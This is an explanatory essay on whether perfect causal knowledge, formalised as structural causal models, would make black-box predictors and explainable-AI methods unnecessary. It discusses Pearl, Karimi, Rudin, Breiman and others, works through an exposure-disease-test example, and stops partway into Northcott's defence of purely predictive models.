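# Would perfect causal knowledge make black-box prediction and interpretability unnecessary?

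## Background: causal models, opaque predictors and interpretability

A causal model describes which variables in a domain produce which others, and by what rule. A predictive model only estimates one variable from others, and it can do this well without any account of what causes what. Machine learning has produced many accurate predictive models that are so complicated that nobody can follow how they get from input to output. People call these black boxes, and a large research field, interpretability or explainable AI (XAI), tries to make them understandable.

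Suppose someone knew exactly how the variables in a domain cause one another. They could then predict outcomes, compute the effects of actions, and explain why things happened. Opaque predictors and the tools for interpreting them would then seem unnecessary. This is the replacement argument. Its plausibility depends much on what "perfect causal knowledge" includes and on whether the thing to explain is the world or the model. The word "unnecessary" is also ambiguous.

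### Black boxes and the methods for interpreting them

Courts in the United States use a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again after release. It computes each score from more than 130 factors, using a formula that its owner does not publish. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses COMPAS as a recurring example and distinguishes two ways a model can be a black box: its function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary. Publishing a proprietary formula would not make it less complicated. The replacement argument is about what people could understand or do without, so it concerns complexity rather than secrecy. A black-box predictor, in this sense, is a model that maps inputs to a prediction in a way people cannot follow even if they can read all its parameters,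 as with a large neural network.

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines interpreting as explaining or giving the meaning of something in terms a human can understand. One approach is to build a model that people can follow from the start, such as a short list of if-then rules. The other is to keep the black box and explain it afterwards. Karimi (2026) catalogues the many methods for doing this in *Position*. Feature attribution scores each input's contribution to the output. Saliency maps mark the regions of an image that most affect the result. Counterfactual explanations describe the smallest change to the input that would have flipped a decision, such as how much more income a loan applicant would have needed. Mechanistic interpretability traces the computation inside a neural network, component by component.

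*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) uses a surrogate model to explain a black box's decision about one person. The method trains a simple rule-based predictor to copy the black box's behaviour on cases close to that person's, and someone then reads the rule. It assumes only that one can query the black box as often as one likes.

Black boxes are usually paired with interpretability methods because a team picks the most accurate model, that model is opaque, and a judge or doctor who has to act on its output wants reasons. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) documents one such case and concludes that the black box together with after-the-fact explanations performed well. The black box was the most accurate predictor in the study, with an AUC of 0.917 against 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input.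 (AUC measures how well a score ranks true cases above the rest; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

Rudin rejects the pairing, at least where the stakes are high. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off, and points out that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. The two works disagree less than they seem to, because Rudin claims that the difference is often insignificant on structured data with meaningful features, and the gap of 0.017 that the 2026 paper counts as a real loss is not large. The 2018 survey also allows that a black box may not need explaining when no decision depends on its prediction.

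### Structural causal models

The usual formal object for causal knowledge is the structural causal model, or SCM, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as four things:

- background variables $U$ (also "exogenous"), whose values come from factors outside the model;
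- observed variables $V$ ("endogenous"), whose values come from other variables in the model;
- a mechanism for each observed variable, $v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$, which computes its value from its direct causes $pa_i$ and its background factors $u_i$;
- a probability distribution $P(U)$ over the background variables.

The arrow in the mechanism stands for an assignment, so it cannot be reversed like an ordinary equation. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. If the graph has no loops, the values of all the background variables determine the values of all the other variables.

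Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat structural equations, which SCMs use, as one framework among several. Another starts from "potential outcomes", the results each person would have under each treatment. Most writing on causation and explainable AI uses SCMs, however, and they make it easy to state what complete causal knowledge would consist of.

We can use an SCM to address three kinds of question. Observational questions are about what seeing one variable tells us about another. Interventional questions are about what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, written do(X = x). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) adds that interventional questions are typically about the future results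 of a possible action, while counterfactual questions are typically about the past.

Causal models get their causal content from the notion of intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill whose flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match has set the flame from outside. The new flame affects how the meat cooks but not the gas level. Formally, the intervention replaces the flame's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows that point into the flame.

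### An example: exposure, disease and test

In a hypothetical population, 30% of people are exposed to a hazard. A disease affects 20% of the exposed and 5% of the rest. A test for the disease is positive in 90% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't. The causal graph is the chain exposure → disease → test.

Take 10,000 people. Of the 3,000 exposed, 600 fall ill; of the 7,000 others, 350 do. That makes 950 ill people, or 9.5%. The test comes out positive for 855 of them and for 905 of the 9,050 healthy, 1,760 positives in all. So the chance that somebody with a positive test has the disease is

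$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{855}{1760} \approx 48.6\%.$$

Now suppose that a technician rigs the machine to print "positive" for everyone. This is the intervention do(test = positive). It replaces the test's mechanism with a constant and touches nothing upstream, so 950 people in 10,000 are still ill:

$$P(\text{disease} \mid do(\text{positive})) = 9.5\%.$$

A positive result is good evidence of disease because disease normally produces it. Once something else produces it, the evidence is gone.

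Exposed people fall ill at a rate of 20% whether we observe their exposure or cause it, because nothing in this model influences both exposure and disease. Removing the hazard altogether, do(exposure = no), would lower the overall disease rate from 9.5% to 5%.

When something does influence both, seeing and doing can even lead to opposite conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues build an SCM in which a drug raises the chance of survival for patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and lowers it for everyone else. Physicians mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have. As a result, 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if no one did.

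The percentages so far are not enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. To answer that, we have to specify the background factors and mechanisms that make some exposed people ill and leave others well. Here is one way to specify them, with the three factors independent of one another.

| Variable | Background factor and its shares | Mechanism |
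|---|---|---|
| Exposure | near the hazard (30%); not near it (70%) | exposed if near the hazard |
| Disease | ill in any case (5%); ill only if exposed (15%); never ill (80%) | combine the person's type with their exposure |
| Test | reads correctly (90%); reads wrongly (10%) | report the disease status, or its opposite |

These mechanisms reproduce all the percentages above. Computing the counterfactual then takes three steps, which Karimi, following Pearl, calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means using the known facts to learn about the background factors. The patient was exposed and fell ill, so she is either of the type that falls ill in any case or of the type that falls ill only if exposed, with odds of 5 to 15. Action means setting exposure to "no". Prediction means running the mechanisms again with her background factors unchanged. She stays healthy if she is of the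 second type, so the answer is 75%.

Now change one row. Let 20% of people be of a type that falls ill only if exposed, 5% of a type that falls ill only if *not* exposed, and 75% never ill. The exposed still fall ill at a rate of 20% and the unexposed at 5%, so all the observational and interventional figures stay put. But the answer for our patient is now 100%. A hazard that protects some people may be odd biology, but no survey or trial of these three variables could rule it out. This is not a freak of the example. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost any SCM there are others that agree with it on every interventional fact and disagree on some counterfactual. (Whether counterfactual questions have a definite meaning at all is itself in dispute; they name the statistician Philip Dawid among the sceptics.)

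### Three grades of "perfect causal knowledge"

Someone who claims to know all the causes in a domain may have any of three quite different things in mind.

The causal graph alone is the least detailed kind of causal knowledge. The graph exposure → disease → test shows that changing the test result would not affect who has the disease, since no arrow leads from test to disease. It also shows that among people who have the disease, exposure carries no further information about the test result. But the graph gives no numbers, and it doesn't show whether exposure causes or prevents the disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a graph contains strictly less information than the equations behind it.

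People often use "causal graph" more broadly to mean the graph together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) call this a causal graphical model in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. Their table lists it as able to predict under ordinary conditions and under interventions, but not to answer counterfactual questions. In the example, it is enough to calculate the 48.6% and the 9.5%, but the answer for the exposed patient could still be anywhere between 75% and 100%.

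A full causal model, which the literature calls a fully specified SCM, includes the graph, the exact mechanism behind each variable, and the probabilities of all background factors. Anyone with the table above can compute every observational, interventional and counterfactual probability involving these three variables. But they still mostly get probabilities rather than certain answers. If they know only that a patient tested positive, the right estimate is 48.6%, and studying the mechanisms further would not improve it.

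Improving on it requires facts about the patient. Her chance of disease rises to 69.2% if she was also exposed and drops to 32.1% if she was not. The limit of this process is the complete state, which consists of the actual values of all background factors in her case. Suppose she lives near the hazard, is of the type that falls ill only if exposed, and has a test that reads correctly. Then every probability is 0 or 1. She is exposed, ill and positive, and without the hazard she would have been healthy and negative. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) calls such an assignment of background values a "context", and a model together with a context a "causal setting".

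"Knowing all the causes" could mean having a full causal model or knowing the complete state, so the two are easy to confuse. A full causal model describes how disease arises in general, while the complete state includes which type each person is. A claim about prediction that is true given both may be false given only the causal model.

### Explaining the world and explaining the model

Suppose that a hospital trains a black-box predictor on plenty of exposure and test data, and that its scores come to match the true probabilities of illness. It gives an exposed patient with a positive test a score of 69.2%. If she is ill, the hazard and her susceptibility help explain why, but the test result does not. The test result does explain most of her score, since changing that input alone to "negative" lowers the score to 2.7%.

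So the test result is an effect of disease in the world and a cause of the score in the model. An intervention on the predictor's input moves the score and makes nobody healthier. Karimi accordingly keeps two SCMs apart, the world's and the model's. A question such as why most successful applicants are male concerns the world's; a question about a network's internal weights concerns the model's, in which the network's layers and outputs are themselves the variables. (He goes on to argue, with theorems, that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for complete answers to the main questions of XAI. He also holds that a network's own causal model needs a causal abstraction before people can understand it, that is, a simpler causal model whose variables and interventions correspond faithfully to those of the detailed one.)

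Explanations in XAI mostly explain models. Rudin says this explicitly, and *Learning from learning machines* (2021) makes the same point about methods that highlight the features behind a good prediction. That paper reserves "interpretability" for using a model to learn about the world and "explainability" for explaining the model itself. But most writers use the two words interchangeably, usually to mean understanding how a model reaches its outputs.

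An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in the data, so a surrogate model could copy the predictions fairly well with a rule that includes race. The surrogate would then give a defendant a reason that the original model did not use. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted its own model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

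Interpreting a model may still be a way to learn about the world. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) find in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that methods for ranking a model's inputs by importance can, under certain conditions, give insight into the process that generated the data. The hospital's predictor shows why the conditions matter. A ranking of its inputs would almost certainly put the test above the exposure, which is correct if the ranking is read as showing which variable carries more information about who is ill, but wrong if it is read as showing what makes people ill.

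### Two senses of "unnecessary"

A predictor may be unnecessary in the sense that nobody needs it for prediction any longer. The hospital's black box is unnecessary in this sense, because anyone with the full causal model can work out the 69.2% by hand. It is a much stronger claim that the predictor no longer has any value at all, since the hospital might want to keep it for other reasons, such as its speed or its existing connection to the patient records.

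The same ambiguity affects interpretability. Someone who has the full causal model does not need to interpret the hospital's predictor to learn why people fall ill. Whether interpreting the predictor would have any other value depends partly on whether the hospital is still using it.

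## The case that complete causal knowledge would replace both

No one seems to have defended the replacement argument in print. Various authors accept one or another of its premises but mostly draw other conclusions from them, so the version below is a reconstruction. Here, "perfect causal knowledge" means a full causal model, since a causal graph alone gives no numbers.

1. People use opaque predictors because they do not know the mechanisms that produce the outcome.
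2. A full causal model determines the answer to every observational, interventional and counterfactual question about its variables.
3. So anyone who has the full causal model can get from it whatever they would have asked an opaque predictor for (from 2).
4. So nobody who has the full causal model needs an opaque predictor (from 1 and 3).
5. People want to interpret a predictor only because they rely on it and it is opaque.
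6. So nobody who has the full causal model needs interpretability either (from 4 and 5).

"Needs" has its weaker sense here, so someone might still keep an opaque predictor for convenience. The premise about ignorance is necessary, though the next two lines may seem sufficient without it. If people also used opaque predictors for some other reason, such as speed, having the answers available in principle would not make the predictors unnecessary.

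Could a very good black box still predict better than the causal model? Not from the same inputs. Write $Y$ for the outcome (1 if the patient is ill, 0 if not), $p(X)$ for the true probability of illness given the inputs $X$, and $q(X)$ for the black box's score. The average squared error of the score splits into two parts:

$$E[(Y-q(X))^2] = E[(Y-p(X))^2] + E[(p(X)-q(X))^2].$$

The last term is never negative, so no score beats $p(X)$ on average, and anyone with a full causal model that includes the inputs can compute $p(X)$. In the example of exposure, disease and test, the lowest error that any predictor, including the hospital's black box, can reach from exposure and test result is about 0.047. If the black box also takes in an X-ray, however, the causal model has to include how the disease affects the X-ray's pixels, which is more than "knowing the causes of disease" usually means.

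### Ignorance of causes as the reason for using black boxes

An argument from medical ethics supports the premise about ignorance by contrasting two professions. Structural engineers know what determines whether a bridge will stand: its site, materials, design tolerances and loads. They can assign values to these factors, simulate the structure accurately enough for practical purposes, and tell a client why one choice is fixed and another negotiable. Their explanations are good because their causal knowledge is comparatively complete.

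Medicine rarely has complete causal knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century though why it works remains uncertain. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible mechanisms. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In medicine, a well-tested result therefore often deserves more trust than the explanation for it. On this argument, where causal knowledge is lacking, doctors should choose a more accurate system over an explainable one, validate it for a specific task, and use it only for that task.

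Doctors may accept a black box because they lack the causal knowledge that the bridge engineer has. If they gained that knowledge, this case for the black box would no longer hold. The contrast therefore supports the replacement argument, but only partly, because it concerns what justifies using black boxes in medicine. An engineer who knows all the relevant equations may still want a quick approximation to them.

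The replacement argument is most persuasive in a pneumonia case from the same literature. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting death from pneumonia, which was more accurate than the alternatives, gave asthma patients a lower risk than the general population. Hospitals tend to send asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra care lowers their death rate. They chose a less accurate but transparent model in which they could correct the weight on asthma. One can reply that the network correctly forecast risk under standard care, and that nobody should have expected it to estimate the risk without such care, which is a separate causal question.

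Suppose the hospital had a full causal model of asthma, intensive care and death. It could compute both P(death | asthma), which is low, and P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)), which is high. The arrow from asthma to intensive care would show why the two probabilities differ, so nobody would have to look inside a network to find out.

### What causal models add to data fitting

Judea Pearl makes a claim close to the premise that a full causal model answers every kind of question. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) ranks observational, interventional and counterfactual questions, and observes that a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds. For example, the interventional question of what will happen if a shop doubles its price is the same as the counterfactual question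 of what would happen had the price been twice its current value.

The translation does not run in reverse. Sales records do not settle what doubling the price would do, because customers may react to the new price differently from how they reacted to past ones, unless the shop reproduces the market conditions of an earlier time when the price was that high. More data of the same sort do not help, and neither does a cleverer training objective. Pearl therefore puts deep learning on the same level as textbook curve-fitting, for as long as a system only optimises some property of the observed data. (This limit applies to passive observation. A system that learns from experiments, or from text in which people report experiments, has more to go on.)

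So data fitting cannot replace causal knowledge. The replacement argument makes the opposite claim, that causal knowledge can replace data fitting, and Pearl does not make it. In the procedure he describes, a researcher supplies a causal graph and a question, an algorithm derives a formula for the answer, and data then fill in the formula. If a variable $Z$ influences both $X$ and $Y$, and nothing else does, the formula for the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is

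$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z).$$

Somebody still has to estimate $P(Y \mid X, z)$, and he says that deep learning excels at this kind of estimation. A person who knows only the graph may therefore want to use a black box for this part of the causal calculation. Fitting is unnecessary only with a full causal model, which already contains these probabilities.

Pearl himself ends the 2018 paper by calling for a "symbiotic collaboration of data and models", and in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021) he again asks for a balance between fitting data and interpreting them. There he defends causal models partly on grounds of speed, because early in the COVID-19 pandemic the data were sparse and unreliable, and people had to act on prior models of how epidemics spread. He also argues that machines must deliver their conclusions in terms of cause and effect,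 because people organise their knowledge of the world that way.

Pearl takes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin a historical example in which poor causal models predicted worse than no causal model. Babylonian astronomers were masters of black-box prediction and far more accurate than the Greeks, whose models had circular tubes full of fire with small holes that people saw as stars. But the Greek habit of modelling led Eratosthenes to measure the radius of the earth. The Babylonians' greater accuracy doesn't undermine the replacement argument, because the calculation with squared errors shows that a complete and correct causal model can't predict worse than no causal model.

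The sociologist Paul Allison makes a more cautious statement about prediction. His *Prediction vs. Causation in Regression Analysis* (2014) mostly explains how the two uses of regression differ. For instance, omitting a variable can ruin an estimate of a causal effect, but it matters much less to a forecaster, who only wants the best forecast from the available variables. Allison adds that one could argue that a correct causal model is likely to be the better basis for prediction in the long run, because it should be more stable over time and across populations. He calls this plausible but, when a reader asked about it, said he knew of no research on the question. He also says that forecasters can't wait for the long run.

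The running example shows where the stability would come from. Suppose the hospital switches to a cheaper test that is wrong 30% of the time instead of 10%. Among 3,000 exposed people, 420 of the 600 ill and 720 of the 2,400 healthy now test positive, so an exposed patient with a positive result has a 36.8% chance of being ill. Anyone with the full causal model can get this figure by changing one row of the table. The black box, trained on the old test, still gives 69.2%. Karimi appeals to the general principle that when circumstances change, typically one mechanism changes and the others stay the same. But somebody has to notice that the test has changed and find out its new error rate, because a causal model that nobody updates would also give 69.2%.

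### Karimi's theorems on explanation

Karimi's position paper comes closest to formalizing the part of the argument about interpretability. He starts from the familiar complaint that explainable AI (XAI) has no ground truth, with metrics that conflict and methods that fail basic sanity checks despite their attractive mathematical properties. He thinks the true causal model of the system is that ground truth, and that researchers have hardly looked for it. To make this precise, he reduces the field's many methods to six questions.

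| Questions | Subject | A correct answer matches the true SCM in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What explains the distribution of the data? 2. What factors generate them? | Data | the distribution of the observed variables and the factors behind it |
| 3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs? 4. How do its internal mechanisms work? | Model | the effects of changing inputs, and the internal causal structure |
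| 5. Why did the model make this decision? 6. Why would a different input have changed it? | Decision | the counterfactual outcome in the particular case |

The right-hand column is his definition of an "accurate and complete" answer: one that coincides exactly with what the true SCM implies.

His sufficiency theorem states that full access to the true SCM is enough to answer all six questions, provided that the SCM has no loops, no unmeasured common causes and well-defined background variables. The proof takes the questions in turn. The mechanisms and the probabilities of the background factors together generate the data and determine its distribution. One can see how a model turns inputs into outputs by following the equations from the input through the intermediate variables to the output, and analyze a particular decision by abduction, action and prediction. The result is unsurprising,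 since an SCM is the kind of object from which all these things can be computed.

Following the equations from input to output works only if the AI model's inputs, hidden layers and outputs are among the variables of the SCM, and Karimi includes them. A full causal model of exposure, disease and test does not contain the hospital's predictor, so someone with that model could answer the two questions about the data but none of the four about the predictor and its decisions. The theorem is therefore about someone who knows both how the disease arises and how the network computes its scores, which is much more than the replacement argument assumed.

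The necessity theorem states the converse, that any model that differs from the true SCM in even one mechanism, or in the probabilities of the background factors, answers at least one of the six questions incorrectly. Karimi has to assume that the six questions form a "separating family", meaning that any two different SCMs in the class under consideration give different answers to at least one of them. The two versions of the disease table in the running example illustrate this, since only a counterfactual question distinguishes them. Karimi's own example is a pair of causal graphs that imply the same patterns in observed data but point some arrow in opposite directions. An intervention on that arrow distinguishes the two graphs.

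Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the true SCM and $\hat{\mathcal{M}}$ a different one. By the assumption, $Q(\hat{\mathcal{M}}) \neq Q(\mathcal{M})$ for some question $Q$. The correct answer is by definition $Q(\mathcal{M})$, so $Q(\hat{\mathcal{M}})$ is wrong.

Necessity is close to true by definition here. The definition makes an answer correct only if it agrees with the true SCM, and the assumption guarantees that every other SCM disagrees with the true one somewhere.

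The assumption also fails unless one restricts the class of models. For example, $X$ might copy the result of a fair coin flip in one model and take the opposite value in another. The mechanisms differ, but both models give the same probabilities, effects and counterfactuals for all observed variables, because they differ only in which side of the coin is labelled heads. Either the class must exclude such pairs, or a correct answer must include the labels of unobserved factors.

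Even where the theorem holds, a particular question may need only part of the true model. The theorem shows that no wrong model answers every question correctly, which is a weaker claim than "necessity" suggests. For example, we can calculate the 48.6% chance of disease after a positive test without knowing which people fall ill only if exposed. Karimi accepts something like this when he writes that correlation-based explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

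The longer proof in his appendix adds an argument that doesn't depend on the definition, but it is weak as it stands. He says that without causal information we cannot tell how a model's inputs affect its outputs, since a hidden variable might influence both. But a trained network's output depends only on its input and any randomness its designers built in, so anyone who can query the network can set the input and observe the output.

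The worry becomes real when people want the explanation in terms other than the network's raw inputs. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020), an earlier work with a similar thesis, addresses this situation. It proposes that explaining a black box means finding which features, from a set that people can interpret, make a causal difference to its output. A method that ranks features by importance may give a high rank to a feature that is merely correlated with something outside the set that the black box actually tracks. Acting on the explanation would then fail. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) also treats causal assumptions as necessary for reliable explanations.

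*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) provides the best evidence of this kind. It explains a predictor using a causal model of the concepts people use to describe the predictor's inputs. The paper points out that two fully specified SCMs can both fit the data yet generate opposite explanations of the same predictor, each presented as certain. Someone who picks the wrong SCM would then be wrong about the predictor, regardless of how anyone defines a correct answer. This is a good reason to think that some explanations need correct causal knowledge, though not that all of them need the whole true SCM.

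Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and replies that the theorems define an ideal, as the Bayes-optimal classifier does for prediction. That classifier uses the true probabilities to pick the most probable outcome given the inputs. We almost never have it, but it sets the limit that real classifiers approach, and the true SCM would likewise set the limit for explanations. Every practical XAI method would then count as approximate causal discovery. Karimi admits that this replaces one hard problem with another, since inferring the true SCM from data is very difficult. But he would rather the field work on that problem openly than produce another explanation method with no way to judge it.

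The comparison is helpful, but Karimi's theorems lack an independent measure of how good an explanation is. We can define a classifier's error rate without mentioning the Bayes-optimal classifier, so it is a real result that no classifier has a lower error rate than the Bayes-optimal one. A closer parallel would start from an independent test of explanations, such as how well people can anticipate a model's mistakes after reading them, and then prove that explanations from the true SCM do best on it.

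He does not advocate replacement, however. His thesis is that explainable AI *is* causal inquiry. He describes mechanistic interpretability as a successful and exact case of causal discovery, carried out on a network's own computations, and he wants more research like it. He adds that even a perfect SCM of pixels would need a causal abstraction to help people. If he is right, someone with complete causal knowledge of a network would not need to interpret it further, but only because the interpreting would already be done.

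### Accuracy and explanation in one model

Evidence that causal models can be understandable and perform as well as black boxes would support the replacement argument. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) come close to claiming this in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*. They call causal models inherently explainable and argue that causality can "soften or resolve" several conflicts, including the one between performance and explainability. They attribute that conflict to high-performing models' use of tangled correlations, which behave unpredictably when someone changes a meaningful variable. A causal model represents how such changes propagate, so a person can use it to work out what would have altered the result.

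Binkyte and colleagues resolve the conflict partly by changing what counts as performance. A model can score well on ordinary accuracy by using any correlation that holds in the data at hand. They want developers to aim instead for accuracy under interventions, which requires relationships that still hold after the interventions. That may well be the better target for a model that people will use in changing conditions, but it doesn't resolve the conflict for a developer who cares about ordinary accuracy.

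They illustrate the claim with synthetic data on whether patients return to hospital within 30 days. The causal graph contains the patient's age group, laboratory results, insurance type, the hospital, and measurement artifacts that differ between hospitals and predict readmission without reflecting patients' health. The explicitly causal method uses the graph to drop variables that do not cause readmission or that would let age influence the prediction unfairly. It performed best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with only partial causal knowledge, trained across several hospitals, outperformed it at a hospital not used to train either method.

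This is weak evidence for replacement. The simulation uses a single invented SCM, as Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. It measures explainability as the share of variation in the predictions that comes from causally justified features, so a method that keeps only those features scores well by design. It doesn't test whether anyone understood the predictions better.

The causal method also had only the graph, and used it to choose inputs for a predictor. The replacement argument is about computing the prediction from a full causal model, which can be much more accurate. In the running example, a forecaster who kept only exposure, and dropped the test result because it is not a cause of the disease, would have an average squared error of 0.081, hardly better than the 0.086 from predicting 9.5% for everyone. A forecaster with the full causal model would keep the test result, reason backwards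 from effect to cause, and have an error of 0.047.

### Whether opacity is the only reason to interpret

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), an influential account of what interpretability is for, gives some support to the premise that people want interpretation only because a predictor is opaque. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that many systems, such as software that sorts mail by postal code, do without explanations, either because errors have no serious consequences or because people have studied and tested the system enough to trust it. They argue that explanation becomes necessary when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something people care about and cannot fully write down.

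"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. Incompleteness leads to errors of unknown size. A full causal model removes one kind of incompleteness, ignorance of mechanisms, and leaves probabilities that people can handle in the ordinary way. If ignorance of mechanisms were the only kind, the need for interpretability would come from missing causal knowledge and would disappear once that knowledge was complete.

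Doshi-Velez and Kim give five illustrations of the need for interpretability, and complete causal knowledge would help much more with some than with others. One is scientific understanding, where people want explanations that they can turn into knowledge. A full causal model would give them much of what they want. Another is safety. Nobody can list all the situations in which a complex system might fail, or test every possible input. A causal model that included the system would specify what happens in each situation, but people would still have to find the dangerous situations and recognise them as dangerous.

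The remaining three concern what people value. Lenders may want a "fair" classifier without being able to say exactly what fairness requires. A causal model can show that an applicant's sex affects the decision through occupation, but it can't settle whether that effect is discriminatory. Developers may also give a system the wrong objective, as when a clinical system controls cholesterol but ignores whether patients will keep taking the treatment. Full causal knowledge would show how many patients stop, but someone would still have to decide that this should count. And when two clear objectives compete, such as privacy and accuracy, a hospital could know exactly how much accuracy it would lose for each gain in privacy and still have to choose between them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes the related point that neither algorithms nor experiments are enough to repair a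 flawed problem formulation.

A defender of replacement can answer that these are reasons for people to think harder about their values rather than to look inside a predictor. Once a hospital decides directly from a causal model, its staff can see which variables affect the decision and argue about whether they should, so nothing is hidden from them. This is a fair answer for a small causal model like the one with three variables. It works for a model with millions of variables only if people can follow the model, which the definition of a full causal model doesn't guarantee.

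### Conditions for the conclusion

The conclusion follows only if several things hold that the premises leave unstated or take for granted:

- The causal knowledge includes exact mechanisms and probabilities, and it covers every variable from which the opaque predictor draws information. Where people want certainty about a single case, it has to include the complete state as well.
- People can compute the answers from the causal model quickly enough to use them. That a model determines an answer does not mean that anyone can work it out.
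- People can understand the causal model. If they can't, they have exchanged one black box for another, and the reason for wanting interpretation applies to the new one.
- People can acquire the causal knowledge without the predictors and interpretability methods that it is supposed to replace. Otherwise these become unnecessary only after they have done their work.
- Every reason for interpreting a predictor is at bottom a reason for learning about the world, or else the predictor is no longer in use. A hospital that keeps its network running may have questions about the network that no knowledge of the disease will answer.

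## The case for prediction without causal explanation

The replacement argument starts from the claim that people use black-box predictors because they don't know what causes the outcome. Many statisticians and some philosophers of science would object that prediction is an aim of its own, with its own standard of success, and that people can pursue it without a causal model and sometimes should even when they have one. Much of this is compatible with the replacement argument, since people who forecast well without causal knowledge might not need the same tools if they had it. The argument is threatened only if someone with full causal knowledge could still forecast worse than a black box.

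### Breiman's two cultures

The best-known defence of prediction as an aim is the statistician Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He describes nature, rather than the predictor, as a black box that turns inputs into responses. He estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to what he calls the data modelling culture. They assume a formula for the inside of the box, such as a linear regression plus random noise, estimate its coefficients from data, and draw conclusions about nature from them. The other 2%, the algorithmic modelling culture, treat the inside as unknown. They look for any function that predicts the responses, such as a decision tree or a neural network, and judge it by its accuracy on cases they did not use to build it.

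He had formed his views as a consultant. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to know which of the thousands of compounds it sampled each year contained chlorine, since many toxic compounds do. A trained chemist could work out a compound's structure from its mass spectrum, but the work was slow and there were too few chemists. Breiman had the spectra of 30,000 compounds of known structure. He used 25,000 of them to build a decision tree from 1,500 yes-no questions about a spectrum. On the other 5,000, the tree was 95% accurate both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. This case is a problem for the premise about ignorance, because chemists knew how to read the spectra and Breiman put some of their knowledge into the questions. The EPA wanted a predictor because applying that knowledge by hand took too long.

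Breiman's other example was a failed attempt to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead for the EPA. People knew roughly how the ozone formed. Car exhaust collected under a layer of warm air, and sunlight turned it into ozone. Emissions hardly varied between weekdays, so the ozone level depended on the weather. Breiman's group had seven years of readings on more than 450 meteorological variables. They fitted large regressions to the first five years and tested the result on the last two, but the final predictor raised too many false alarms. Neither general causal knowledge nor the predictive tools of the time produced a usable forecast.

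Breiman argues that the conclusions people draw from data models describe the model's mechanism rather than nature's. One university study, for example, regressed academics' salaries on gender and 25 other variables, found a significant coefficient for gender, and reported this as strong evidence of discrimination without first checking whether a linear model suited the data. The standard tests of fit are weak. In a simulation with seven inputs, they did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear. Different models can therefore pass every check on the same data and imply different mechanisms. Breiman thinks it is better to judge a model by how closely its outputs match nature's on new cases.

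Breiman's complaint is about guessing what is inside the box, so it doesn't apply to someone with a full causal model. The complaint may not even require dividing statistics into two cultures. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) argues that he repeatedly confuses data models in general with simple parametric ones, since writing $Y = f(X) + \epsilon$ and leaving $f$ entirely open already assumes a data model. *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled* (2020) recalls that the statisticians David Cox and Emanuel Parzen objected that an algorithm with no account of how the data arise is less useful for science.

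Breiman gave algorithmic models an F for interpretability and thought that accuracy generally required complexity. But he also observed that many different models often fit the same data equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) uses this observation to argue for predicting with interpretable machine learning instead of his black boxes. If that is right, even people who know nothing about causes and care only about accuracy may not need an opaque model.

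### Putting empirical success first

In *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?*, the philosopher Robert Northcott (2017) extends the argument beyond statistics to sciences that study messy systems outside the laboratory. Researchers in these sciences often develop theories and mechanisms first and hope that explanation will follow, even when the theories predict poorly. He thinks they should aim for empirical success by any means, including purely predictive models, which do not try to represent causal structure.

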